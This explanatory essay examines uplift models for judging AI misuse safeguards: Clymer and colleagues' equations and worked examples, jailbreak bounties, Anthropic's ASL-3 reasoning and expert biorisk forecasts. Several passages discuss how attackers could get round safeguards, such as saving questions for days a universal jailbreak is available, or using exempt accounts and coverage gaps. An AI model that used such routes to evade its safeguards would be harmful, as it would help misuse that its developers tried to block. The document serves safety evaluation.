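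Motive is harder to match. Anthropic offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak and calculated that this pays $520 an hour if a skilled person needs 50 hours. But 50 hours is the average for people who succeeded. At 4,000 hours per success, the same reward pays $6.50 an hour, and many skilled people would reasonably choose to do something else. If few jailbreaks are submitted, the reason may then be low pay rather than strong safeguards. Anthropic plans to watch for this by counting active red-teamers and checking whether jailbreaks sell for more elsewhere.

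Clymer and colleagues would pay contractors a wage plus a bonus for results, and drop those who do much worse than the others, partly to keep contractors from getting bored. The developer would have to keep the dropped contractors' hours in the data, or the estimate would again cover mainly people who succeed. Clymer and colleagues also extend some tests to months, because the attackers of most concern may work that long, and a contractor who runs out of ideas after a week reveals little about somebody who would carry on for a year.

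Red-teamers also have permission, so they can send hundreds of suspicious requests without worrying about the police, and a ban can only lower their score. An attacker who fears detection may send fewer requests, wait longer between them or give up altogether. A time penalty accounts for the hours lost to a ban but not for the fear of arrest. In this respect, safeguard evaluations probably understate how much a safeguard hinders a cautious attacker, though they may be more accurate for a reckless one.

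A developer that wants to release a model chooses the red team, the pay, the time allowed and the pass mark, and each choice can make the safeguard look stronger than it is. Clymer and colleagues would exclude red-teamers who own shares in the developer, since they gain from the model's release. The US digital-rights group CDT (2025) similarly recommends independent experts because employees have a strong interest in the outcome.

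Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies have an incentive to play down how serious outside researchers' findings are, and that confidentiality agreements can stop those researchers from publishing them. People who test a model without an agreement may break its terms of use and have no clear legal protection. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers before release, so it too has relationships to protect. Developers could leave less room for convenient choices by publishing the pay, the hours and the pass mark before testing begins, much as researchers pre-register a trial.

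## How does an uplift model turn effort into harm prevented?

How much harm a safeguard prevents depends both on how much effort it takes to get past and on how patient attackers are. An uplift model combines the hours a red team needed to get past the safeguard with estimates of how long attackers persist and how often they succeed, to calculate the expected harm that the assistant adds each year.

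Clymer and colleagues described an uplift model in May 2025 and put an interactive version online. The AI Security Institute, whose staff worked on it, wants developers to be able to set a threshold in advance and use safeguard test results to decide whether they may release an AI model. It presents the method as one possible way to do this.

### What goes into the model

The model has seven inputs. Threat-model experts, who specialise in how a particular harm could come about, supply most of them.

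| Input | Meaning | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| a | Number of attempts per year | Threat-model experts |
| D | Average damage per successful attempt | Threat-model experts |
| f(t) | Willingness to pay: how the time that actors spend before giving up is distributed | Threat-model experts |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no assistant | Threat-model experts |
| p_pre(t) | The same with a helpful-only model | Threat-model experts, using tests of what the model can do |
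| Q | Harmful requests a novice makes per month with a helpful-only model | Threat-model experts, using the same tests |
| E(r) | Evasion cost: time needed to get r requests answered despite the safeguards | The red team |

Of the model's inputs, only the effort needed to evade the safeguard comes from testing it. Uplift trials can inform the two success curves, but the number of attempts, the damage and attackers' persistence are matters of judgement. The next section examines how good such judgements are.

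### The four equations

Equation 1 defines uplift as the difference between two levels of risk, one with the safeguarded assistant and one with no assistant:

U = R_post − R_none

Equations 2 and 3 calculate those two levels in the same way:

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

The integral averages the chance of success after each length of time, weighted by the share of actors who spend that long. Multiplying this average by the number of attempts gives expected successes per year, and multiplying that by the damage per success gives expected harm.

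Equation 2 in the paper has p_pre where p_none appears above. This is almost certainly a misprint, because Clymer and colleagues define p_none but never use it, and they describe this step as estimating the risk without the assistant. The printed equation subtracts the risk of the helpful-only model from the risk of the safeguarded one, so it gives a negative uplift for every safeguard that works.

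Equation 4 brings in the red team's result:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r/Q is the time someone with a helpful-only model takes to make r requests. Suppose a novice with that model makes 20 requests a month and has a 2% chance of success after the first month. If getting the same 20 answers from the safeguarded model takes two extra months, the novice reaches 2% at the end of month three. With the helpful-only model, the novice would have made 60 requests by then and might have a 10% chance.

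Repeating this for every number of requests moves each point on the helpful-only curve to the right by the time lost, without changing its height. The shifted points form the curve for the safeguarded model. The safeguard prevents harm because some actors give up before they reach them.

### A worked example

In this invented example, there are ten attempts a year, and actors give up after one, three or twelve months. Each percentage is the chance that an attempt succeeds by the time the actor stops.

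| Time spent | Share of actors | No assistant | Helpful-only | Safeguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 3 months | 30% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 12 months | 10% | 5% | 30% | 12% |
| **Expected successes per year** | | **0.08** | **0.72** | **0.21** |

For the safeguarded model, the calculation is:

10 × (0.6 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.1 × 12%) = 0.21

Subtracting the 0.08 successes expected with no assistant leaves an uplift of 0.64 for the helpful-only model and 0.13 for the safeguarded one. The safeguard therefore prevents 0.51 successes a year, or about one every two years, and removes 80% of the uplift. (Damage per success multiplies every figure equally, so the example leaves it out.)

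Actors who persist for a year make up a tenth of the total but account for 0.07 of the remaining 0.13 in harm. The safeguard removes 89% of the uplift for people who stop after three months, but only 72% for those who stop after twelve. To reduce the remaining harm, a developer would have to slow down the few actors who persist longest.

In the safeguarded column, a user has a 2% chance after three months, which a helpful-only user has after one, so the safeguarded user has spent two of those three months on evasion. If the helpful-only curve is linear between its points, this delay takes up between two thirds and three quarters of actors' time in every group.

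### Two repairs to equation 4

With a stronger safeguard, equation 4 can give the absurd result that the assistant's uplift is negative. Suppose actors lose nine tenths of their time. Someone who works for twelve months then makes only as much progress as a helpful-only user makes in 1.2 months, and has a 2.8% chance of success, compared with 5% without any assistant. Across all three groups, expected successes fall to 0.058 a year, below the 0.08 expected with no assistant.

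The uplift comes out negative because the model assumes that attackers keep making every request however long the answers take. A real attacker could give up on the assistant and return to search engines and textbooks. The simplest fix is to use, at each point in time, the higher of the result of equation 4 and the chance of success without an assistant. Expected successes are then 0.092, and the uplift is small but positive, at 0.012.

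This floor slightly overstates the risk, because someone who has wasted four months on jailbreaks has only eight left for other methods. Some attackers may end up worse off than if they had never tried the assistant. But a developer arguing that a product is safe would need evidence of this before counting it in the product's favor, and equation 4 as printed counts it automatically.

The other repair is to account for variation between attackers. Clymer and colleagues define the evasion cost as a random variable, because one person may find a jailbreak quickly and another may never find one, but equation 4 treats it as a single number. A developer who used the average in that equation could be badly wrong. Suppose that half of the people who work for three months lose no time to evasion and the other half lose four months. The average loss is two months, which leaves one month of progress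 and a 2% chance of success. But the half who lose no time have a 10% chance, and the other half run out of time and fall back to the 1% chance they would have had without AI, so the true average is 5.5%.

Developers should therefore calculate the chance of success for each possible evasion time, then average those chances. Averaging the times first could give a very different result in practice, since very few people in Anthropic's public challenge finished the list.

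### Changing what nobody has measured

Nobody has measured how long would-be attackers persist, or how their number would change if an assistant were available. The next table changes these inputs one at a time. For comparison, the last row changes the result of the safeguard test.

| Change to the example | Remaining uplift (successes per year) | Share of uplift removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 80% |
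| Persistence is 50/25/25 instead of 60/30/10 | 0.225 | 76% |
| The safeguarded assistant's presence halves attempts | 0.025 | 96% |
| The safeguarded assistant's presence doubles attempts | 0.34 | 47% |
| Actors lose half their time to the safeguards, not two thirds or more | 0.27 | 58% |

If a quarter of actors, rather than a tenth, persist for a year, the remaining uplift rises by more than 70%, but the share of uplift removed hardly changes. More patient attackers do better with either version of the assistant, so most of the change cancels out when the share is calculated. A developer can therefore be fairly confident that a safeguard removes about three quarters of the uplift and still not know whether the remaining uplift is acceptable. With a threshold of 0.15 additional successes a year, the example passes if a tenth of actors persist and fails if a quarter do, and no existing data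 could show which split is right.

The number of attempts matters even more. A safeguarded assistant might lead to fewer attempts than there would be without it, if people who would have started with a textbook ask the assistant instead, lose their accounts and give up out of fear. If attempts fell below about 3.8 a year, the assistant would prevent more successes than it caused. It might also increase attempts, because people who have heard that AI can help with a crime may attempt the crime without knowing how well the safeguards work.

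The helpful-only model could also lead more people to attempt misuse, in which case the safeguard reduces uplift by more. If attempts would rise to 20 with a helpful-only model and stay at 10 with the safeguarded one, uplift falls from 1.36 to 0.13, a reduction of 90%.

### Which assumptions err on the safe side?

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and argue that a developer can make every one conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. This is true of some of them, but not of the most important one.

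The model assumes a fixed number of attempts each year, spread evenly over time, whether or not the assistant exists. Leaving out deterrence is conservative, since people who never start can only reduce the risk, but leaving out people whom the assistant attracts can understate the risk. Entering a higher number of attempts doesn't fully correct this, because the model uses the same number with and without the assistant. In the example, entering 20 attempts gives an uplift of 0.26, but if the assistant has doubled attempts from ten to 20, the correct figure is 0.34. The model's figure is 0.08 too low because it subtracts successes that the ten additional actors would have had without the assistant, when they would not have tried. Using a separate number of attempts for each case would fix this, but someone would have to estimate both.

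The model also counts only attempts that last more than two weeks, so it excludes any harm that an assistant could help someone cause within days. Clymer and colleagues leave these rapid threats as an open problem, partly because a developer could not patch a jailbreak in time.

The assumption that attempts are independent matters less than it seems to. The expected number of successes is the sum of each attempt's chance of success, so correlation between attempts doesn't change it. Correlation does change how the harm is spread over time. An average of 0.21 successes a year could mean a single attack about every five years, or five attacks in one year out of every 24 because several groups used the same jailbreak. Society might cope much worse with the second pattern. The average would rise if one group's success taught others what to do.

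The model also assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. It therefore counts an account ban as lost hours and ignores arrests, which end an attempt altogether. Ignoring arrests is conservative because it understates the harm a safeguard prevents. But the model also ignores that an assistant could help someone carry out a more damaging attack in the same time.

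Clymer and colleagues also assume that attackers make the same requests of the safeguarded model, in the same order, as they would of the helpful-only one. A sensible attacker would be more selective. Someone with 20 questions might find 15 of the answers in a library and use a jailbreak only for the five where it saves the most work. Evading the safeguard could then take a fraction of the effort that the uplift model estimates, so this assumption makes the safeguard look more effective than it is against anyone who plans ahead.

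The last assumption is that attackers want a fixed number of answers per day and gain nothing from more. Clymer and colleagues recommend setting this number at an upper bound. That is conservative in a test of patching, where the number determines how many answers someone can collect before the developer fixes the jailbreak. In equation 4, however, a higher number makes the safeguard look more effective. If novices make more requests per month, the safeguarded user has to extract more answers to match each month of a helpful-only user's progress, and so appears to lose more time.

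For example, suppose evasion takes the same time per answer throughout, and actors lose two thirds of their time to it at the assumed request rate. If novices actually need only half as many answers, they lose half their time, and the remaining uplift roughly doubles, as in the last row of the table above. A cautious developer would need a high request rate for the patching test and a low one for equation 4.

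In the accompanying safety case, the only evidence offered for the claim that all these assumptions are conservative is expert assessment.

### When a universal jailbreak appears

The equations describe a safeguard of constant strength, but a safeguard can fail suddenly if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues simulate this to find out how quickly a developer would have to react.

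In the simulation, attempts begin on random dates. Until the jailbreak appears, each actor's chance of success follows the safeguarded curve. From then on it follows the helpful-only curve, starting from the point with the same chance of success. Someone who is three months into an attempt in the worked example has a 2% chance, which a helpful-only user reaches after one month. Two more months take this person to the helpful-only user's three-month figure of 10%, compared with about 4% if the safeguard had held. The simulation adds up the expected successes among attempts that end on each day, converts the total to an annual rate and averages it over many runs. (As printed, the pseudo-code seems to add the earlier 2% again at the end, for a total of 12%, which would overstate the risk a little.)

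With the paper's example settings, annual risk rises for some months after release, because attempts take time, and then levels off. When the jailbreak appears, risk starts rising again, and it crosses the developer's threshold three months later. The developer in the safety case has promised to correct a dangerous deployment within one month, which leaves a two-month margin. It would do this by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, by restricting access to the assistant.

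Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary and suggest that developers practise their response before release. The three-month period depends on the settings. In the worked example, if each success counts when the actor stops, a universal jailbreak would raise the annual rate of uplift from 0.13 to about 0.3 within one month, 0.5 within three, and eventually 0.64. The rate would cross a developer's threshold of 0.2 in under two weeks.

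Briefly crossing the threshold would add little harm in itself. In the example, the jailbreak would cause less than 0.01 additional expected successes in its first month, although actors would keep the answers they collected and could use them later. The main purpose of a quick response is to stop the rate from staying high.

The simulation adds three assumptions. The first is that a jailbroken assistant is as useful as a helpful-only one, which is pessimistic because many jailbreaks degrade the answers. The second is that an actor's progress depends only on their current chance of success and which assistant they have, so someone who is halfway through can switch from one curve to the other. The third is that the jailbreak does not change how many people attempt misuse or when they start. This is optimistic, because news of a working jailbreak could prompt a wave of attempts while the safeguards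 are down.

### How much weight can the output bear?

Clymer and colleagues call their work "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none, but advise caution wherever a safety argument depends heavily on the model's details.

They usually handle uncertainty by choosing cautious inputs, but they warn that too much caution would burden companies with false alarms. Cautious choices compound quickly. Suppose a developer takes the worked example and assumes that a quarter of actors persist for a year, that the assistant doubles the number of attempts, and that actors lose only half their time. None of these assumptions is extreme, but together they give a remaining uplift of 0.98 successes a year. That is more than seven times the original estimate, and more than the 0.64 originally estimated for a model with no safeguards. With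 these inputs, a developer could not pass any useful threshold, however good its safeguards were.

The model is more dependable for comparisons in which the uncertain inputs cancel out. It can show whether one safeguard leaves less uplift than another, or whether patient or impatient attackers cause most of the remaining harm. It can also compare safeguards with measures outside the developer's control. Clymer and colleagues point out that better public defences would lower the damage per success, or the chance of success with or without AI. In the example, halving the damage per success would reduce harm as much as preventing 0.105 of the 0.21 successes that remain with the safeguard in place, including half of the 0.08 that no safeguard on the assistant could prevent.

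### Anthropic's argument in words

Anthropic chose not to calculate expected harm when it justified its ASL-3 safeguards in the same month. It said that nobody had yet shown empirically that AI helps individuals obtain and use weapons of mass destruction, and that there were no solid real-world statistics from which to estimate the risk. It concluded that it could not confidently quantify the probability of a catastrophe or the expected damage.

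It therefore set itself the qualitative standard of identifying the most likely ways AI could help someone cause such harm and putting significant obstacles in their way. It was concerned with harm beyond what attackers could have done with the tools of 2023. That baseline stays fixed as other AI products improve, unlike the one Clymer and colleagues use.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives a threshold of 2.8 for the uplift ratio in its trial of planning a biological attack. Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70. Although Opus 4 was below the threshold, Anthropic was not comfortable ruling out the need for stricter safeguards, so it applied them. The report gives only a verbal rating for the harm that remains with those safeguards in place. Anthropic says trial results are hard to translate into real-world danger because it does not know how skilled attackers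 are, experts disagree about the importance of practical know-how, and the tests use proxy tasks.

Anthropic assumes that a non-expert needs answers to dozens of questions, so it considers a jailbreak of little use if it works for only one question or ruins the quality of the answers. When it announced the measures, Anthropic said they did not aim to defend against non-universal jailbreaks. Its main concern was a universal jailbreak that anyone could find with an internet search.

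Anthropic estimated that such jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It argued that they are hard to find and that few people have a reason to look, because the classifiers block a narrow set of topics and legitimate researchers can apply for an exemption. It also expected its reward scheme and its monitoring of online forums to reveal most jailbreaks, and thought that patching one would often help block others. These are reasonable grounds for expecting strong jailbreaks to be rare, but the report includes no calculation that derives the estimate from them.

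We can apply the estimate to the worked example by assuming that attackers make progress only on days when a jailbreak is available, so everything takes them five to ten times as long. With the floor in place, the remaining uplift is then between 0.012 and 0.056 successes a year, a more than fourfold range. Across that range, the safeguards remove more than 90% of the uplift.

But an attacker could also save up questions, ask them when a jailbreak appears and do other work in between. At Anthropic's rate, a jailbreak would be available on 9 to 18 days in three months. A novice who got three useful answers on each of those days, the limit that Clymer and colleagues give, would have 27 to 54 answers, which amounts to the "dozens" that Anthropic thinks an attacker needs. If the attacker lost no time by waiting, the uplift could approach the 0.64 of a helpful-only model. It would also matter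 whether the days were spread out or consecutive, because if they were consecutive, an attacker who gave up after a month might miss them all.

Anthropic covered other routes more briefly and judged each one unlikely. An attacker might find or buy a private jailbreak, misuse another customer's exemption, or steal the model. An uplift model would need a probability for each route and add them up. Several unlikely routes can together be more probable than the main one, and readers can't check this from a verbal argument.

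### How the verbal estimates have fared

When Anthropic revisited its estimate in February 2026, it had learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025, so the figure of one day in five to ten looked, if anything, too pessimistic. Its searches of private forums had found none either, but it conceded that it might not have got into the forums where people trade them. Jailbreaks reported through the reward scheme and by outside testers had taken longer to fix than it had hoped. It had also cut back on reviewing conversations after they took place, one of its original ways of spotting jailbreaks, because it had not found the results useful enough to act on.

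The wording of some judgements changed too. In 2025 Anthropic thought it unlikely that an attacker would find a strong private jailbreak. In February 2026 it called this "plausible", though it noted that extensive testing had found only a few jailbreaks and that most seemed to degrade the answers. Its overall rating for this category was "very low but not negligible". A reader can't tell from this wording whether the company's estimate of the probability had doubled, risen tenfold or stayed the same.

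The rating also changed six months later, when Anthropic's August 2026 report reclassified the February risk from "very low" to "low", as the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Discussing the report's rating for a different danger, thezvi complains that these terms have no strict definitions. Without strict definitions, nobody can say how much a change from "very low" to "low" should affect a release decision.

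The August report also disclosed a failure that neither kind of argument had accounted for. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, and the lapse does not show that any of them misused the models. But the uplift model assumes that the safeguards stay in place, a separate claim that the safety case by Clymer and colleagues supports mainly with the developer's own commitments.

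Even a small gap in coverage can matter. In the worked example, if 5% of attempts came from people the safeguards didn't cover, the remaining uplift would rise from 0.13 to 0.16. The same calculation applies to customers with exemptions. In February 2026, one life sciences company could exempt up to 10,000 of its users from Anthropic's classifiers, and a few hundred other users had exemptions. Anthropic vets these customers, so they are probably much less likely than other users to attempt an attack, but the uplift model has no input for exempt customers.

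### Has any developer published a model of this kind?

As of early October 2026, no AI developer appears to have published a quantitative model that estimates expected harm from the measured effort needed to evade a safeguard. The closest published work comes from outside the companies, such as the estimates by Murray and colleagues for nine types of cyberattack. Developers have published parts of the calculation, including uplift ratios, hours of red-teaming and the share of recorded attacks that their classifiers block.

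Anthropic has also proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, aimed at cybersecurity misuse, and says that developers and governments have no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. A common scale would help developers compare the effort needed to evade safeguards. To calculate expected harm, they would still have to estimate the number of attempts and how persistent attackers are.

Without claiming to know these inputs, a developer could still publish a model that gives the remaining uplift for a range of values and states which values would change its decision. In the worked example, with a threshold of 0.15 and everything else unchanged, the developer would report that it could release the assistant only if doing so raised the number of attempts by less than about 10%. Outsiders could then argue about that figure, which they cannot do with a rating of "low".

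## How good are the expert judgements that the models depend on?

A developer who publishes results for a range of inputs still has to decide which values are plausible. The developer has to rely on experts to estimate the number of attempts, attackers' persistence and the damage per success, and researchers have had few chances to check how good such estimates are.

### Inputs that nobody has measured

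The GovAI report *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates these inputs for one threat, an attempt by an individual or a group of up to five people to start an epidemic. The table shows how far apart different kinds of evidence can be.

| Input | Evidence | Righetti's estimate (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| People with a science or engineering degree who would try, per million per year | Past terrorism cases: about 0.01. Comparison with plots against US presidents: about 0.1. Expert survey: 0.01 to 100 | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) |
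| Share of those who work for one month who carry on for a year | Case studies of earlier plots: 5–45%. Expert survey: about 5% | 8% (2–30%) |
| Deaths if the attack starts an epidemic | Natural pandemics | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) |

Answers to the survey question about how many people would try differ by a factor of 10,000. Righetti suspected that some respondents had misread the question, and gave more weight to historical comparisons. But historical records omit plots that people abandoned or that the police kept quiet. Public sources show about 0.3 incidents a year in the US involving the poison ricin, while some specialists told Righetti that the true number of people with such intentions was above ten a year.

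Righetti estimated persistence largely from bomb plots and shootings, and checked the result against how long people keep up diets and gym memberships. By this estimate, about 1/t of the people who put in one month are still working after t months, so about a third reach three months and a sixth reach six.

This rule can convert a delay into an estimate of misuse prevented. Suppose a plan takes three months with a helpful-only model and six with a safeguarded one. The share of actors who last long enough falls from 32% to 16%, so the safeguard stops half of those who would otherwise have lasted. The share falls from 20% to 7% at the low ends of Righetti's intervals and from 60% to 40% at the high ends, so the same delay would stop between a third and two thirds of these actors, a narrow range compared with the uncertainty about how many would try. Adding three months to a one-year plan would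 stop only about a fifth.

Even this moderate uncertainty can change whether a model passes. In the previous section's worked example, the developer met its threshold if a tenth of actors persisted for a year and missed it if a quarter did. Both figures lie within Righetti's interval of 2% to 30%.

### What experts forecast

The survey that Righetti drew on is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). It covered 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%. That rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the benchmark on which novices with AI later did so well.

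Respondents also forecast the effect of safeguards. They first imagined that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, and the median expert's forecast rose to 1.25%. They then imagined that two safeguards were also in place. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes both. The first required developers of leading models to keep the parameters private and protect the models against jailbreaks. The second required companies that make DNA and similar molecules to order to screen their customers and orders. With both in place, the forecast fell to 0.4%.

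Taken at face value, the measures remove 89% of the added risk (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). But the 0.4% applies to both measures together, so the fall can't all be attributed to AI safeguards. Screening would also hinder attackers who use no AI, so part of the fall may come from the 0.3% risk that existed before. The Institute's summary doesn't specify how much effort an attacker would need to get past the imagined protection against jailbreaks. One respondent may have pictured a delay of a week and another a delay of years, so a developer can't use the forecast to estimate how much risk a safeguard would remove if it took 50 hours to evade.

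Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. The median forecast was slightly lower for an AI that lets half of all non-experts make influenza (1.25%) than for one that does well on a test about laboratory problems (1.5%), even though the first is far more alarming. The difference may be noise, but it suggests that respondents were reacting more to the general idea of dangerous AI than to the size of the capability described.

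Most respondents also expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. If the experts had meant their conditional forecast literally, their estimate of the risk for 2028 should then have risen towards 1.5%. But the median in a later survey by the same institute, described below, was again 0.3%. The later survey used a slightly different definition of an outbreak, and its respondents may have given credit to safeguards that developers had introduced in the meantime. People may also not hold such conditional forecasts very firmly.

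The medians don't show how widely the experts disagreed. In the later survey, a quarter of respondents put the annual risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. If a developer set its threshold at 0.1%, many qualified people would put the risk above it and many below.

### A forecast that met a result

Active Site's laboratory trial let researchers compare forecasts with an outcome. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of novices would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

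| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasts | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| **Trial result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.8** |

The trial was small, so its results are only approximate. Five of the 76 people without AI succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 15%, a range that includes the median forecast of 12%. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, which is compatible with about 1% to 13%, well below the 27% forecast. The forecasters were therefore more clearly wrong about how well people would do with AI, which matters most for estimating uplift.

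Superforecasters came closest on both success rates, and virologists were furthest off. The virologists may have underestimated how hard their own routine work is for a beginner. But the ratio between their two medians was the closest to the result, and almost equal to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues estimated for the core tasks from all their data. By this measure, the virologists misjudged novices more than they misjudged AI. Parry and colleagues found that none of the differences they tested between groups was statistically significant, and they warn against drawing firm conclusions from one noisy comparison.

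The two known errors in expert forecasts were in opposite directions. AI did well on a virology test sooner than experts expected, but it helped novices in a laboratory less than they expected. A developer therefore can't correct expert forecasts by shifting them all up or all down.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents learned the results and again forecast the risk of an outbreak in 2028 that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

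Parry and colleagues also asked what would follow if a repeat of the trial with newer models found a fivefold uplift (25% success with AI and 5% without). The median forecast of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%.

Suppose that 0.1 percentage points of the current 0.3% risk grow in proportion to novices' success and the other 0.2 points don't depend on it. The risk would then be 0.7% after a fivefold increase in novices' success and 1.2% after a tenfold one, very close to the forecasts. If respondents were thinking this way, they attributed about two thirds of the current risk to things that a safeguard aimed at novices would hardly affect. These may include laboratory accidents, which were covered by the definition of "human-caused".

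Respondents agreed much more closely the second time, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so some of this agreement may be imitation. For a repeat of the trial in 2026, half of the forecasts for the AI group fell between 6% and 7.5%. One more success among 77 people would move the result by 1.3 percentage points, nearly the whole width of that range. Many respondents seem to have taken the published 5.2% and added a little.

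All of this tests only forecasts about laboratory skill. It doesn't test forecasts about how many people would attempt an attack, how long they would keep going, or how many would give up because of a safeguard. Someone could judge beginners' laboratory work very well and still be badly wrong about terrorists' motives. The trial also produced an answer within months, whereas forecasts of outbreak risk are almost impossible to check. Rejecting a forecast of 1.5% a year at the usual 5% significance level would take about 200 years without an epidemic.

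### Multiplying one judgement by another

A structured risk model replaces one large question with several smaller ones and multiplies the answers. Righetti starts with the number of people who have the education and money to attempt an attack. The next steps are the share who could make a virus, the share of those who would not be stopped, and the share who would try in a given year. Multiplying by the chance that an attack starts an epidemic gives the annual risk, and multiplying that by the deaths in such an epidemic gives the expected harm. (Persistence enters through the second step, since people who try for longer are more likely to succeed.)

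Righetti runs the calculation once for the present and once for a future in which AI passes two thresholds. In that future, AI enables an additional 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus such as influenza, and it helps people write attack plans that a panel of specialists finds satisfactory. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals from a simulation that repeatedly draws a value for each input.

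| | Baseline | With AI past both thresholds | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out the attack | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) | 18 and 24 |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 70 and about 85 |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 240 and about 250 |

The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk grows only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people come from groups that Righetti considers less likely to attack. Righetti also assumes that AI doubles the share of science and engineering graduates who would attempt an attack. The uplift model of Clymer and colleagues can't represent that increase because it holds the number of attempts fixed.

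The last column shows how uncertainty grows along the chain. The range is 18-fold for the number of capable people and 240-fold by the time the calculation reaches deaths. A simpler case shows why. Suppose a model multiplies n inputs, each with an interval whose top is ten times its bottom. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the interval for the product has a ratio of:

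10^√n

With four inputs, the ratio is 100. It is less than 10,000 (10⁴) because an overestimate of one input often offsets an underestimate of another. If all four errors are in the same direction, as they may be when every estimate comes from one person or one school of thought, the ratio is 10,000.

Small changes in an estimate can also have a large effect when a model multiplies a chain of probabilities. In a rough check on laboratory success, Righetti considers a protocol with 14 difficult steps. A 3% chance of error at each step gives a 65% chance of finishing without a mistake (0.97^14), while a 10% chance of error gives 23%. Few experts could say with confidence which error rate is right for a person they have never met. Righetti adds that treating the steps as independent makes success look too unlikely, because someone who has managed ten steps is probably good enough to manage the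 eleventh.

Wide intervals also make the choice between median and average more important. Righetti reports medians, but an uplift model should use the average harm, which a small chance of enormous harm pulls up. If the simulated values follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms form a bell curve, the average is about four times the median. The baseline would then be roughly 8,000 deaths a year instead of 2,000, and the figure with AI nearly 60,000 instead of 14,000. Righetti values the additional 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, so the scenario only just reaches the level at which OpenAI's framework defines harm as severe. Using averages would put it far above that level.

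The sevenfold increase in the risk of an epidemic is more dependable than either figure behind it. Both calculations share several inputs, such as the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, so an error in one of these would move both results in the same direction. For this reason, AI might still make a difference even though the top of the baseline interval, 1.4%, is higher than the central estimate with AI, 1.0%.

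Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1% a year at baseline and 0.6% with AI, a sixfold increase. That is close to Righetti's result, but the report they reviewed contained Righetti's numbers, and Righetti had worked on the survey that supplied some of the evidence. The three sets of estimates are therefore less independent than they look. The report also mentions that experts using similar models of nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions.

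### Does cybercrime give experts more to go on?

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts experts on cybercrime, who can consult decades of incident records, with specialists in biological attacks, who have to reason about events that have never happened. One might expect the cybercrime experts to agree with each other more. The paper recommends panels that include experts on biological weapons and people who run biodefences, as well as training in how to express uncertainty.

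Experts agree more on some of the models' inputs than on others. Murray and colleagues used a version of the Delphi method, which *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes as repeated rounds of estimates with anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the inputs for one type of attack, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. They differed moderately on the chance that each step would succeed, which has to lie between 0 and 1. They differed far more on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, which have no upper limit. These are largely the inputs that tests of an AI model or its safeguards can't supply. Disagreement also grew when Murray and colleagues asked about more capable AI.

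Each expert gave a best guess and an interval for every input, in a format designed to reduce overconfidence. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the intervals express the expert's uncertainty within the model. They don't account for steps or kinds of attacker that the model may omit, so the true uncertainty is larger than the published ranges.

In the same project, the language models that stood in for experts closely matched the human panel on probabilities, but gave lower estimates of uplift for the open-ended quantities. Even where the models and the people agree, both could be wrong. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants worried that nobody has validated such substitutes, and strongly wanted to find out whether they work.

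Like Righetti's AI scenario, the cybercrime models contain no safeguard. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, whether by evading the safeguards or by using an open-weight model. Their estimates cover the world with no assistant and the world with a helpful-only model. To estimate the third world, with the safeguarded model, a developer would need more judgements, about how hard the safeguards are to evade and how long attackers would keep trying.

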